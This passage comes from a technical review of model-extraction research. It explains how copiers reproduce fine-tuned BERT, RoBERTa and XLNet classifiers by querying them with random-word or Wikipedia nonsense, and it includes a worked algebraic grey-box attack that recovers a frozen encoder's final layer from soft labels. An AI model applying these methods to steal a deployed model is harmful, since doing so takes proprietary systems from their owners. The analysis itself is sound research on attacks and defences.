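Both reasons are plausible, but neither is enough alone. A hard yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, while an answer span in a 120-word passage is one of 7,260 possibilities, or up to 12.8 bits. But a hard sentiment label also carries at most one bit, and random words were enough to copy the sentiment classifier well. The victim's errors don't fully explain the failure either, because WIKI partly succeeded with the same inaccurate victim and the same kind of answers. The random passages must have contributed to the failure, because the answer to a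 BoolQ question depends on the claims in the passage, and random words contain none.

WIKI's success was slow and partial:

| | 0.1x | 0.5x | 1x | 5x | 10x | 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 63.3% | 69.9% | 76.1% | | | |
| WIKI | 62.1% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 72.7% |

At 0.1x the surrogate did no better than always giving the most common answer. At 1x it recovered a third of the victim's margin over that baseline, and at 50x it recovered three quarters. The 50x attack used 471,350 queries, not many more than the 1x attack on MNLI, and cost an estimated $516.05. When the victim returned only hard labels, the 1x surrogate scored 0.8 points lower.

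Agreement with the victim rose faster than accuracy, from 72.5% at 1x to 84.7% at 50x. BoolQ has two classes, so the calculation used earlier for sentiment also works here. At 50x the surrogate repeated about 75% of the victim's mistakes. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, it would have repeated about 27%.

### Which answers depend on the training run

A victim model's answer to a nonsense query can reflect both what any model would learn from the same pretraining and SQuAD examples, and chance differences between training runs, such as the random starting weights of the final layer. Only the first should help a surrogate answer real questions correctly.

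Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victim models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. Compared in pairs, the models' answers agreed at 96.9 F1 on SQuAD training questions, 90.4 on development questions, 53.0 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM queries.

Much of each answer to nonsense was accidental, but far from all of it. Two programs that each picked three words at random from a 120-word passage would agree at about 2.5 F1. The true baseline is probably higher, because real models may favour certain positions and random passages repeat common words, but an agreement of 41.2 F1 is too high to be explained by chance.

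These scores also show how closely two models agree when neither is a copy of the other, a comparison that was missing for sentiment. The table lists them beside each surrogate's agreement with its own victim.

| Test questions | Two separately trained victims (F1) | Surrogate and its victim (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD development questions | 90.4 | 86.6 (WIKI), 78.1 (RANDOM) |
| New WIKI queries | 53.0 | 59.2 (WIKI) |
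| New RANDOM queries | 41.2 | 50.5 (RANDOM) |

On real questions, the surrogates agreed with their victim less than a second model trained on the original data would have. Their agreement was still high, but two competent models would normally agree on such questions, so this is not evidence that the surrogates had learned the victim's peculiarities.

On new nonsense, the surrogates did slightly better than an independent model, by 6.2 points for WIKI and 9.3 for RANDOM. They had learned something specific to their victim, but not much given that each had trained on tens of thousands of its answers. The comparison may understate how much they learned, because a surrogate is a weaker question-answering model than the independent one. Without any victim-specific knowledge, it might have scored below the independent model's 53.0 for WIKI and 41.2 for RANDOM.

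The surrogates did memorise individual answers. In a separate experiment, Krishna and colleagues tested a WIKI surrogate on one in a thousand of its own training queries, about 88, and it reproduced the victim's answers at 96.7 F1, compared with 59.2 on new queries of the same kind. Knowing the victim's accidental answer to one string of words evidently does little to help predict its answer to another.

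BERT tolerates a lot of noise in its training answers. Sen and Saffari used a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, and replaced the correct answers to some of the answerable training questions with random spans from the same passage. With half of those answers replaced, the smaller BERT model's score on answerable test questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9 F1. With 90% replaced, it fell to 32.1. Random spans have no consistent pattern, so their effects on the model largely cancel out, while the effects of the correct answers add up. The accidental part of a victim's answers could cancel out similarly, which would also explain why RANDOM, with the noisier answers, needed more queries than WIKI. The comparison isn't exact, because Sen and Saffari kept the real questions and passages.

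If surrogates learn from what the victims' answers have in common, queries on which several victims agree should make better training data. Krishna and colleagues tested this by ranking the 10x pools of RANDOM and WIKI queries by how well the five victims agreed. The highest-agreement queries trained better surrogates than the same number chosen at random or from the bottom of the ranking, and the gap between top and bottom was largest for small training sets. Agreement may not be the only cause, since the top queries may also look more like real questions. An ordinary copier can't use this ranking because it requires several victims trained on the same data. Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement between several surrogates instead, but they did not try it.

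### Whether people can see the pattern

The shared part might be common sense, if some nonsense questions happen to have a sensible answer that the models find. To check, Krishna and colleagues gave questions to fifteen graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study. Three students answered each of five sets of twenty questions. Two of the sets contained only nonsense questions on which all five victim models had given the same answer.

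| Questions | Students' exact match | Students' F1 | Students' agreement with each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD | 76.7% | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| WIKI, victims unanimous | 23.3% | 32.8 | 45.3 |
| RANDOM, victims unanimous | 21.7% | 31.7 | 29.9 |

The first two score columns compare the students' answers with the SQuAD reference answers for real questions, and with the victims' unanimous answers for nonsense questions. In interviews, the students said they had looked for a name or other entity near words that also appeared in the question. With this strategy, their answers exactly matched the victims' in about 14 of 60 attempts on WIKI and 13 of 60 on RANDOM.

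Word overlap therefore explains part of what the victims had in common, but the students missed most of it. On the RANDOM questions, five models gave the same answer, while the students matched each other no better than they matched the models. The models' common rule must come from the BERT pretraining and SQuAD training set they shared. With only twenty questions in each set, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap from the 76.7% on real questions is too large to be due to chance.

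The other two sets contained nonsense questions on which no two victim models' answers shared a word. Students agreed less on these, at 25.5 F1 for WIKI and 11.7 for RANDOM. People also tended to disagree on the queries where the models disagreed, so human intuition overlaps somewhat with the models' rule.

### Classifiers that pay little attention to word order

Nothing so far explains why a rule that works on nonsense should also work on real text. For sentiment, a simplified classifier suggests an answer. Suppose the victim just added up one weight for each word in the input,

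log(p / (1 − p)) = b + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

where p is the probability of "positive", b is a constant and vᵢ is the weight of the i-th word. A soft label reveals p, so every query gives the copier one linear equation. With a list of 10,000 words there are 10,001 unknowns, and that many independent queries would be enough to find them all. The copier could then reproduce the victim's answer to any real review that used only those words. The queries would not need grammar, because the victim itself ignores word order.

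A fine-tuned BERT is more complicated than this. Still, several studies found that such classifiers often keep their answer when someone scrambles the text.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE. For each task they chose test items that the model had classified correctly, balanced the two classes, and shuffled the words of one sentence per item. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, used the smaller RoBERTa model to test nine ways of destroying a text's meaning. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, used the larger RoBERTa model and made 100 scrambled versions of each MNLI pair, moving every word in both sentences. The table shows how often the models kept their original answer. The results from Pham and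 colleagues and from Sinha and colleagues cover only items that the model had classified correctly before the change.

| Change to the text | Study | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one sentence | Pham and colleagues | 84.0% | |
| Shuffle one sentence | Gupta and colleagues | 84.8% | 79.4% |
| Shuffle both sentences | Sinha and colleagues | | 70.7% |
| Sort one sentence alphabetically | Gupta and colleagues | 83.3% | 79.1% |
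| Delete the least important half of the words | Gupta and colleagues | 82.5% | 69.4% |
| Replace that half with random words | Gupta and colleagues | 78.1% | 63.0% |
| Random guessing | | 50.0% | 33.3% |

The models also remained confident. Across all the changes Gupta and colleagues made, RoBERTa gave its chosen class an average probability of 99.1% on SST-2 and 94.6% on MNLI. Crowd workers, however, chose the correct inference label for only 35% of the altered pairs, compared with 77% of the originals.

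Sinha and colleagues' headline figure is that 98.7% of MNLI items had at least one scrambled version that received the correct label. The 70.7% in the table is better evidence, because a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. Their human comparison also favours the model, because the researchers picked only pairs that RoBERTa classified correctly after scrambling. Two experts labelled 200 of these scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right.

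Deleting words can also leave a model's answer unchanged. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to the model's answer, and stopped when any further removal would change it. SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers scored 80.6 F1 on the full questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones. These models predate BERT, so the behavior did not begin with it. When Sinha and colleagues scrambled the words in their inputs, older networks without BERT-style pretraining kept the correct label even more often than RoBERTa did.

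BERT-type classifiers can use word order when a task requires it. When Pham and colleagues shuffled the words in sentences from CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy on the selected items fell from 100% to 50.7%, about the level of guessing. The pretrained encoder's vectors also depend on word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that fully shuffling a text's words lowered the similarity between BERT's vectors for the original and shuffled versions to 0.724, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A classifier fine-tuned on film reviews seems to make little use of word order, presumably because the words alone are usually enough to determine the label.

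A model can also learn from shuffled text and then classify normal text. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences with their correct labels, and it scored 92.0% on normal SST-2 sentences, compared with 94.0% after normal training. Grammatical training text therefore improved sentiment accuracy by only about two points, which is consistent with the three-point gap between the RANDOM surrogate and its victim.

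Gupta and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may be why Krishna's attack works. It probably explains much of the attack's success on sentiment, although a shuffled review still contains the words its author chose, while nobody chose the words in a RANDOM query. It explains less of the result on MNLI. If individual words were enough, random premises paired with unrelated random hypotheses would have trained a good surrogate, but the surrogate trained on them reached only 54.6%.

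Answering SQuAD questions depends much more on word order. Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of the passage, keeping chunks of the answer's length intact, and BERT's score fell from 91.5 to 62.1 F1. Shuffling across the whole passage lowered it to 35.9. This fits the extraction results. At 1x, the copy trained on WIKI queries, which scrambled only the question, scored 4.5 points below the victim, while the copy trained on RANDOM queries, which also lacked a coherent passage, scored 11.5 points below.

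### Newer language models

Recent experiments on large generative models found similar behaviour. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) measured what share of the characters one can delete from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of a model's output. The average was 65%, and the highest shares were 79% and 86%, for the two models with about 70 billion weights. The prompts totalled only 1,749 characters, so the averages may not hold for other text.

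*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) compares the effects of shuffling words and replacing them. The researchers gave reasoning models written solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the final answers. When they shuffled all the words of the solutions, the models still got between 62% and 90% right. When they replaced the words with random ones, drawn by frequency much as in the RANDOM passages for SQuAD, the models got at most 2.7% right. A copier can still use random-word text that has lost its original answer, because the victim supplies an answer to whatever text it receives.

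*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment closer to extraction, which trained models on text that people can't read. Models fine-tuned on garbled versions of instructions learned to follow instructions about as well as models fine-tuned on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. The garbled instructions still carried the content of real ones, so the result is closer to Gupta's training on shuffled sentences than to copying a model with random words.

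## How much the copy depends on pretraining and on vocabulary

In the extraction experiments described so far, the surrogate and the victim started from the same pretrained BERT model. Krishna and colleagues write that the attack became feasible only because the field had moved to fine-tuning pretrained models. To find out how much pretraining matters, they kept the attack the same and changed the surrogate.

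### Copying with a different pretrained model

A copier may not know which pretrained model the victim's owner started from. Krishna and colleagues tried every pairing of BERT-large and BERT-base as victim and surrogate, and trained all the surrogates on WIKI queries.

| Victim | Surrogate | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
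| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

The larger surrogate did better against both victims, so BERT-large is the better choice when the victim's size is unknown. Matching the victim's size also helped. BERT-base scored 3.2 points higher on MNLI when it copied another BERT-base than when it copied BERT-large. Averaged over the table, choosing the larger surrogate adds about 3 points on each task, while matching the victim's size adds about 2.4 on MNLI and 1.9 on SQuAD. Krishna and colleagues are right to call matching a secondary concern, though on MNLI its effect is only slightly smaller.

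They then copied the BERT-large SQuAD model using XLNet-large, a separately developed language model that shares no weights with BERT. The table below gives F1 scores on real questions for XLNet and for QANet, a much smaller network. When the training questions were real, BERT and XLNet were trained on the human answers and QANet on the victim's.

| Training questions | BERT-large | XLNet-large | QANet with word vectors | QANet without |
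|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD | 90.6 | 92.8 | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| WIKI | 86.1 | 89.2 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| RANDOM | 79.1 | 80.9 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

XLNet copied a BERT-large victim better than another BERT-large did. It led by 3.1 points with WIKI queries and 1.8 with RANDOM, close to its 2.2-point lead on real data. XLNet therefore seems to copy better just because it is better at answering questions. If BERT had gained much from sharing its starting weights with the victim, XLNet's lead should have clearly shrunk when both models trained on the victim's answers.

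### Copying without pretraining

QANet is a question-answering network that predates BERT, and its 1.3 million weights start out random. Krishna and colleagues trained one version with GloVe, a public set of word vectors, and one without. GloVe gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, so it captures some of a word's meaning but not how that meaning changes with the sentence.

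Replacing real questions with strange ones hurt QANet much more than BERT-large. With WIKI queries, BERT-large's score fell by 4.5 points and that of QANet with GloVe fell by 20.6. With RANDOM queries, the scores fell by 11.5 and 23.6. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the victim's answers to real questions and 79.6 when trained on human answers, so the quality of the victim's answers was not the problem.

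Pretraining clearly helped, but these scores don't show that it helps with meaningless text in particular. BERT-large led QANet with GloVe by 11.1 points on real questions, 23.2 on RANDOM and 27.2 on WIKI, so its lead grew at least as much for the queries with real Wikipedia passages. Even without GloVe, QANet learned something from nonsense, reaching 43.2 F1 from RANDOM queries, far above the rough floor of 12.0 that BERT-large scored with the question deleted.

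Comparing QANet with BERT-large doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because QANet also has a different design and less than a two-hundredth as many weights. Krishna and colleagues take QANet's 79.5 F1 on real questions as evidence that it is large enough for the task, but a network that can learn from real questions may still be poorly suited to learning from odd ones. They did not train BERT-large's architecture from random weights on the same nonsense queries, which would have isolated the effect.

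Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) made this kind of comparison with natural text in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*. They fine-tuned BERT-large as a teacher and trained smaller networks of the same general type on its soft labels. The students came in 24 sizes, from 4 million to 110 million weights, and started from either random weights or weights from BERT-style pretraining.

How much pretraining helped depended on the task. In one task, students learned to sort Amazon book reviews into three sentiment classes from the teacher's answers to eight million unlabelled reviews. A pretrained student with 11 million weights matched the teacher, while a student starting from random weights needed 110 million to do so.

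Starting from random weights hurt students more on MNLI. Even after training on the teacher's answers to 1.3 million sentence pairs, these students scored an average of 12% below pretrained models of the same sizes that had learned only from MNLI's human labels. Pretrained word vectors alone gave a student less than 24% of the gain from full pretraining.

Turc and colleagues also replaced the book reviews with less relevant text, keeping the number of documents at 1.7 million. A student that started from random weights, with no pretraining, and trained only on the teacher's answers to Wikipedia paragraphs scored 1.8% below the same kind of network trained on 50,000 labelled book reviews. But its training used about 25 times as many queries as the 1x budget for SST-2, and each query was a whole paragraph.

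For sentiment, pretraining may mainly reduce the number of queries and the model size a copier needs, but it looks much harder to replace for inference. Neither conclusion necessarily holds for random-word queries, because a student that starts from random weights can learn some English from natural paragraphs while it learns the task, but random word sequences contain no grammar to learn.

### Copying an English classifier into other languages

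Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, repeated the random-word attack on MNLI with newer models. Their victim, RoBERTa-large, scored 90.6% and returned only hard labels. They kept the three-word replacement rule and the 1x budget, and drew words uniformly at random from the WikiText-103 vocabulary.

| Surrogate | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy recovered |
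|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 84.3% | 89% |
| XLM-R-large | 78.6% | 79% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.8% | 72% |
| XLM-R-base | 69.0% | 62% |

The best copy recovered more than the 82% that BERT-large recovered with RANDOM queries and soft labels. So hard labels are enough for a good copy even when the queries are random words, a combination that Krishna and colleagues had not reported. Keskar and colleagues didn't run a soft-label version, so we still don't know how much hard labels reduce accuracy. They also tuned the learning rate and the length of training, but didn't say what data they used to choose the settings. If they used real MNLI pairs, an actual copier without those pairs might do somewhat worse.

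XLM-R is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, pretrained on text in over 100 languages. Its large version scored 5.7 points below RoBERTa-large, which means about 560 more wrong answers on the MNLI development set, although Keskar and colleagues write that using XLM-R does not appreciably reduce performance.

In return, the copier gets a classifier for languages the victim can't handle. The researchers queried the victim only with English words, then tested the XLM-R-large surrogate on XNLI, a set of inference pairs that human translators put into 14 languages besides English. The table gives accuracy for two of those languages and the average for all 14.

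| Training data for XLM-R-large | English | Spanish | Urdu | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense only | 77.0% | 71.8% | 60.3% | 67.4% |
| Nonsense, then 1% of MNLI | 82.9% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Nonsense, then 10% of MNLI | 87.4% | 82.5% | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| All of MNLI, no nonsense | 89.1% | 85.1% | 73.8% | 80.3% |

The surrogate trained on nonsense scored 12.1 points lower in English than the one trained on real English pairs, and an average of 12.9 points lower in the other languages. So what it learned from English nonsense transferred to Spanish or Urdu almost as well as what the other learned from real English. It must have learned much of the task using the encoder's vectors, which represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages. Some of the transfer may need no knowledge of the other language, since a rule such as answering "entailment" when two sentences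 share most of their words can be applied in any language.

This is the strongest evidence that a surrogate uses its pretraining when it learns from nonsense. A network trained from random weights on only English words would have no information about what Urdu words mean, and could at best apply rules about repeated words.

Fine-tuning on 1% of MNLI, about 3,900 labelled pairs, after training on the nonsense queries raised English accuracy by 5.9 points. Mixing the real pairs into the nonsense worked less well, giving 82.1% with 1% of MNLI and 85.9% with 10%. There is no comparison with XLM-R-large trained on the same small samples alone. BERT-large reached 81.9% on MNLI from a tenth of the real data alone, so much of the 87.4% in the table might not depend on the answers copied from the original classifier.

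### Words from COVID-19 papers

Keskar and colleagues then changed only the vocabulary. They drew the random words from a collection of scientific papers about COVID-19 instead of from WikiText-103. Common words in the COVID-19 papers included "influenza", "RNA" and "respiratory", while those in WikiText-103 included "television", "family" and "military". The copy's accuracy on MNLI fell from 78.6% to chance.

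The pretrained model and the rule for pairing sentences were the same as before, so neither is enough to make extraction with random words succeed. Keskar and colleagues conclude that extraction is unlikely to succeed when the words come from a different domain than the victim's. The difference in domain can't be the whole explanation, because Wikipedia's vocabulary is also a poor match for film reviews, yet queries drawn from it still produced a good copy of the SST-2 classifier. On MNLI, changing from the task's own vocabulary to Wikipedia's had lowered the scores of Krishna's surrogates by only a few points.

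The drop is also oddly large for a badly chosen vocabulary, since the copy learned nothing useful. The victim may have put nearly all the COVID-19 queries in one class, which would leave the copy at chance. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report what share of the queries fell in each of the three classes. A failed training run would produce much the same result, and the paper doesn't mention repeating the run.

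The rarity of the words may also have mattered more than their subject matter. The researchers describe the two vocabularies by their most common words, but if they sampled the COVID-19 list uniformly, as they had Wikipedia's, most of the words in the queries were rare. In medical papers, many rare words are likely to be abbreviations or the names of genes and chemicals. Restricting the list to its 10,000 most frequent words, as Krishna and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would help separate the effect of rare words from that of medical ones.

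For a copier the result is mainly a practical warning that not every list of real words will do.

### Why pretraining might help

One explanation is that the surrogate needs only a small adjustment. The pretrained encoder already turns sentences into vectors that differ by tone, topic and much else, so the copier only has to learn from the victim's answers which of these differences matter for the task. In the extreme case, the encoder doesn't change at all, and the copier only has to solve for the final layer using algebra.

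If this is right, better encoders should make better copies whatever model the victim started from, as BERT-large and XLNet did. What a copy learns should carry over to any language that its encoder represents well, as it did with XLM-R. Copies that start from random weights should do badly. Queries should also fail if their vectors vary too little in the directions that matter for real text, as might have happened with the COVID-19 words.

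Keskar and colleagues prefer to see extraction as ordinary distillation. They add that the encoder's vectors for real and nonsensical inputs overlap, so what a student model learns from one could apply to the other. If they are right, pretraining is useful but replaceable, and a student with random starting weights should also succeed if its queries are numerous and varied enough. Turc's student model that learned to judge book reviews from Wikipedia paragraphs fits this prediction.

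The two accounts are compatible and differ mainly in how much the copy has to learn from the queries. Training BERT's architecture from random weights on growing numbers of RANDOM queries would help decide between them. If the copy's accuracy kept rising towards that of a pretrained surrogate, pretraining would just be reducing the number of queries needed. If it levelled off far below that, pretraining would be providing something that random queries can't.

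Another possibility is that a copy learns from nonsense because it and its victim started from the same weights. This idea comes from research on what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning.

### Learning through shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from identical weights. According to the summary in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), one small training step on any output of the teacher can't move the student away from the direction the teacher moved in during its own training.

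The reasoning is short if the teacher also takes just one small step. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, and let the teacher's training move it to θ₀ + d. Choose any input x, including random noise, and let J be the matrix that records how each output for x changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs for x now differ from the student's by approximately Jd. The student trains to reduce the squared difference, so with learning rate η its own step is

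s = η Jᵀ J d

The inner product of the two steps shows whether they point in similar directions:

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's step reduced its error on the task, and to a first approximation the student's step also reduces that error or leaves it unchanged. The input can be meaningless because it only affects J. The student learns nothing about the task when Jd = 0, meaning the teacher's step didn't change the teacher's outputs for x.

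None of this follows if the teacher and student start from different weights. The student then has its own J, and the difference between the two models' outputs includes any differences that existed before the teacher's training.

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small network for reading handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher trained on real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and trained to match only the three meaningless outputs, on 60,000 images of random pixels. It still classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

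The theorem covers a single step, so Kitkana and Arora checked whether its mechanism persists throughout full training. The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading 78% of the time. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still learned to match the three outputs as well as before.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with and without shared starting weights. The student reached 75.2% with them and 9.5% without them.

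Even here, the student doesn't need to share all the teacher's weights. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random weights in both hidden layers and kept only the output layers the same as the teacher's. The student still learned to read digits above chance if it had enough meaningless outputs, even when it was a different type of network from the teacher. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomised the layer that produces the digit answers. The student never trains that layer, so the layer has to fit the teacher's internal representation from the start.

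In the language-model version of the experiment, a teacher with a preference for some animal writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers acquires the preference. Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the two models to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared base model is necessary, because a student can recover the preference from the numbers only if it has the same structures that turned the preference into numbers.

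Later results show that a shared base model helps a lot but is not required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students from small Pythia language models. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every student of an unbiased teacher, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two base models had started pretraining from different random weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points.

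Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters passed from one copy of a Qwen model to another through unrelated text, but a Nemotron student showed no measurable gain.

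The advantage of a shared base model may disappear when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, called soft labels. Tang and colleagues trained students this way in a second set of experiments. The preference passed between different base models, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

### Whether shared weights explain the stolen classifiers

The XLNet result shows that extraction with nonsense queries doesn't depend on shared starting weights. XLNet and BERT share none, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If copying relied on the theorem's mechanism, XLNet should have learned almost nothing, but it copied better than BERT.

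This is probably because the two kinds of experiment train on different outputs. In the digit experiment, the student never trains on the outputs for the digits, and only the weights it shares with the teacher connect the meaningless outputs to the task. A copier trains the surrogate directly on the answers they want to reproduce, which contain information about the task regardless of the surrogate's starting weights. Even when both models start from BERT-large, they don't fully meet the theorem's condition, because each begins with its own random final layer.

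Shared pretrained weights could still improve the copy by a few points. BERT-base copied a BERT-base victim better than a BERT-large one, and RoBERTa-large copied a RoBERTa-large victim 5.7 points better than XLM-R-large did. But the first gap may arise because a large model's answers are harder for a small model to reproduce, and the second because XLM-R's limited capacity is split among about 100 languages. One could test this by copying one victim with two BERT encoders of the same size, pretrained on the same text from different random initial weights. Tang and colleagues did something similar with Pythia.

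Distillation with random words also shows that shared weights don't guarantee a good copy. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2020) compressed BERT-base classifiers into smaller student models, using random words as one baseline. The students started from the teacher's own fine-tuned weights, so this isn't extraction. According to *Prompting to Distill* (2022), which used the same scheme, each student took the teacher's first few layers. Even so, a six-layer student trained on random words scored 77.1% on IMDb film reviews, compared with 87.0% for one trained on real reviews. With four layers, the scores were 67.6% and 85.9%.

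Another difference is which queries work best. Li and colleagues found that random pixels taught their student more than real digit images did, which they attribute to noise affecting more of the network's internal features. They saw a similar pattern with a language model that had a preference for cats. A student trained on its answers to random-number prompts showed the preference in 90.8% of responses, compared with 63.1% for gibberish prompts and 34.3% for medical questions. If the same process drove the copying of text classifiers, one might expect RANDOM queries to beat WIKI queries, but WIKI did better on every task and at every budget that Krishna and colleagues tried.

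The COVID-19 vocabulary could test the effect of shared starting weights more directly. Keskar and colleagues report its failure only for XLM-R-large, which starts from different weights than the victim did. A RoBERTa-large surrogate would start from the same weights, except in the final layer. If it learned to classify real sentence pairs from the same medical words, the shared weights would be the most likely reason.

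## Solving for the final layer from random strings

A copier doesn't need to train a surrogate if the victim's owner downloaded a public encoder, kept its weights unchanged (or "frozen") and trained only the final layer. The copier can download the same encoder, so the only unknowns are the weights of the final layer, about two thousand numbers for a BERT classifier with two or three classes. The copier can solve for these weights algebraically, using the victim's answers to almost any set of texts, including random strings.

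*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) develops this attack and tests it on SST-2 and MNLI classifiers. The paper calls the attack "grey-box" because the copier can see inside the public encoder but not the final layer.

### From answers to equations

Let c be the vector that the encoder produces for a text, and let n be the length of c, which is 768 for BERT-base. For each class k, the final layer has a row of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ (left out of the simpler formula given earlier). The score for class k is

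sₖ = wₖ · c + bₖ

Taking the logarithm of the softmax probability gives

log pₖ = sₖ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The last term depends on all the scores at once, but it is the same for every class. Subtracting one class's log-probability from another's therefore removes it:

log p₂ − log p₁ = (w₂ − w₁) · c + (b₂ − b₁)

The left side is the log-odds of class 2 against class 1, which the copier can compute from a soft label. The copier can find c by running the same text through the public encoder. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns: the n numbers in v = w₂ − w₁, and the constant d = b₂ − b₁. For BERT-base that makes 769 unknowns, so 769 queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent.

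Adding classes doesn't require more queries. With three classes, each answer also gives the log-odds of class 3 against class 1, which provides one equation in a second set of 769 unknowns.

The earlier reasoning about an imaginary classifier that added up one weight per word applies exactly to a real BERT classifier, as long as the encoder is frozen. Gibberish works because a text enters the equation only through its vector c, so the text doesn't have to mean anything.

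The attack needs probabilities because a hard label shows only whether v · c + d is above or below zero. This narrows down the weights but doesn't give an equation for them.

### Why a common shift stays hidden

The equations contain only the differences between the rows of weights, so no choice of queries can recover the rows themselves. Adding the same vector u to every row changes every score for a given text by the same amount, u · c. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(u · c), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every text. Adding the same number to all the constants has no effect for the same reason.

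The copier can set w₁ and b₁ to zero and use v and d for class 2. The copy's weights may be very different from the victim's, but both models give identical probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per text. The victim's final layer has weights (3, 1) and constant 0.7 for "positive", and weights (1, 2) and constant 0.2 for "negative". The copier knows none of these six numbers and sends three random strings.

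| Query | Encoder's vector | Victim's probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First string | (1, 2) | 62.25% | 0.5 |
| Second string | (2, 1) | 97.07% | 3.5 |
| Third string | (−1, 1) | 7.59% | −2.5 |

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), so the first is log(0.6225 / 0.3775) = 0.5. The three equations are

v₁ + 2v₂ + d = 0.5

2v₁ + v₂ + d = 3.5

−v₁ + v₂ + d = −2.5

Subtracting the third from the second gives 3v₁ = 6, so v₁ = 2. Subtracting the first from the second gives v₁ − v₂ = 3, so v₂ = −1. Putting both into the first equation gives d = 0.5. These are the differences between the victim's two sets of weights: (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

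The copier can now classify real reviews. If the encoder turns a review into (0.5, 3), the copy's log-odds are 2 × 0.5 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, which corresponds to an 18.2% probability of "positive". The victim's scores for that review are 5.2 and 6.7, and their difference is also −1.5.

The attack would have failed if the third string's vector had been (3, 0), which lies on a straight line with the other two. The third equation, 3v₁ + d = 6.5, would then be twice the second minus the first, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit.

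Rounding causes smaller errors. If the victim returned whole percentages (62%, 97% and 8%), the same calculation would give v = (1.97, −1.01) and d = 0.54. With hundreds of unknowns, these errors can grow much larger. In practice, the copier therefore sends more than the minimum number of queries and uses least squares to find the weights with the smallest total squared error over all the equations. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect that rounding or distorting the probabilities could be an effective defence, but they did not test it.

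### Whether text vectors behave like random vectors

The derivation needs n + 1 queries that give independent equations. To guarantee this, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues assume that the encoder's vectors behave like points drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional cube. The first few vectors span a flat region with fewer dimensions than the cube, as two arrows in a room span a plane. Another random point has zero chance of landing in that region, so each new vector adds a dimension until the vectors span all n.

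Real text vectors are not uniform, and there are only finitely many texts of a given length, but the attack only requires that the vectors don't all lie in one flat region. Even this much weaker condition can fail. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that GPT-2 Small's internal vectors have 768 numbers but only 757 effective dimensions.

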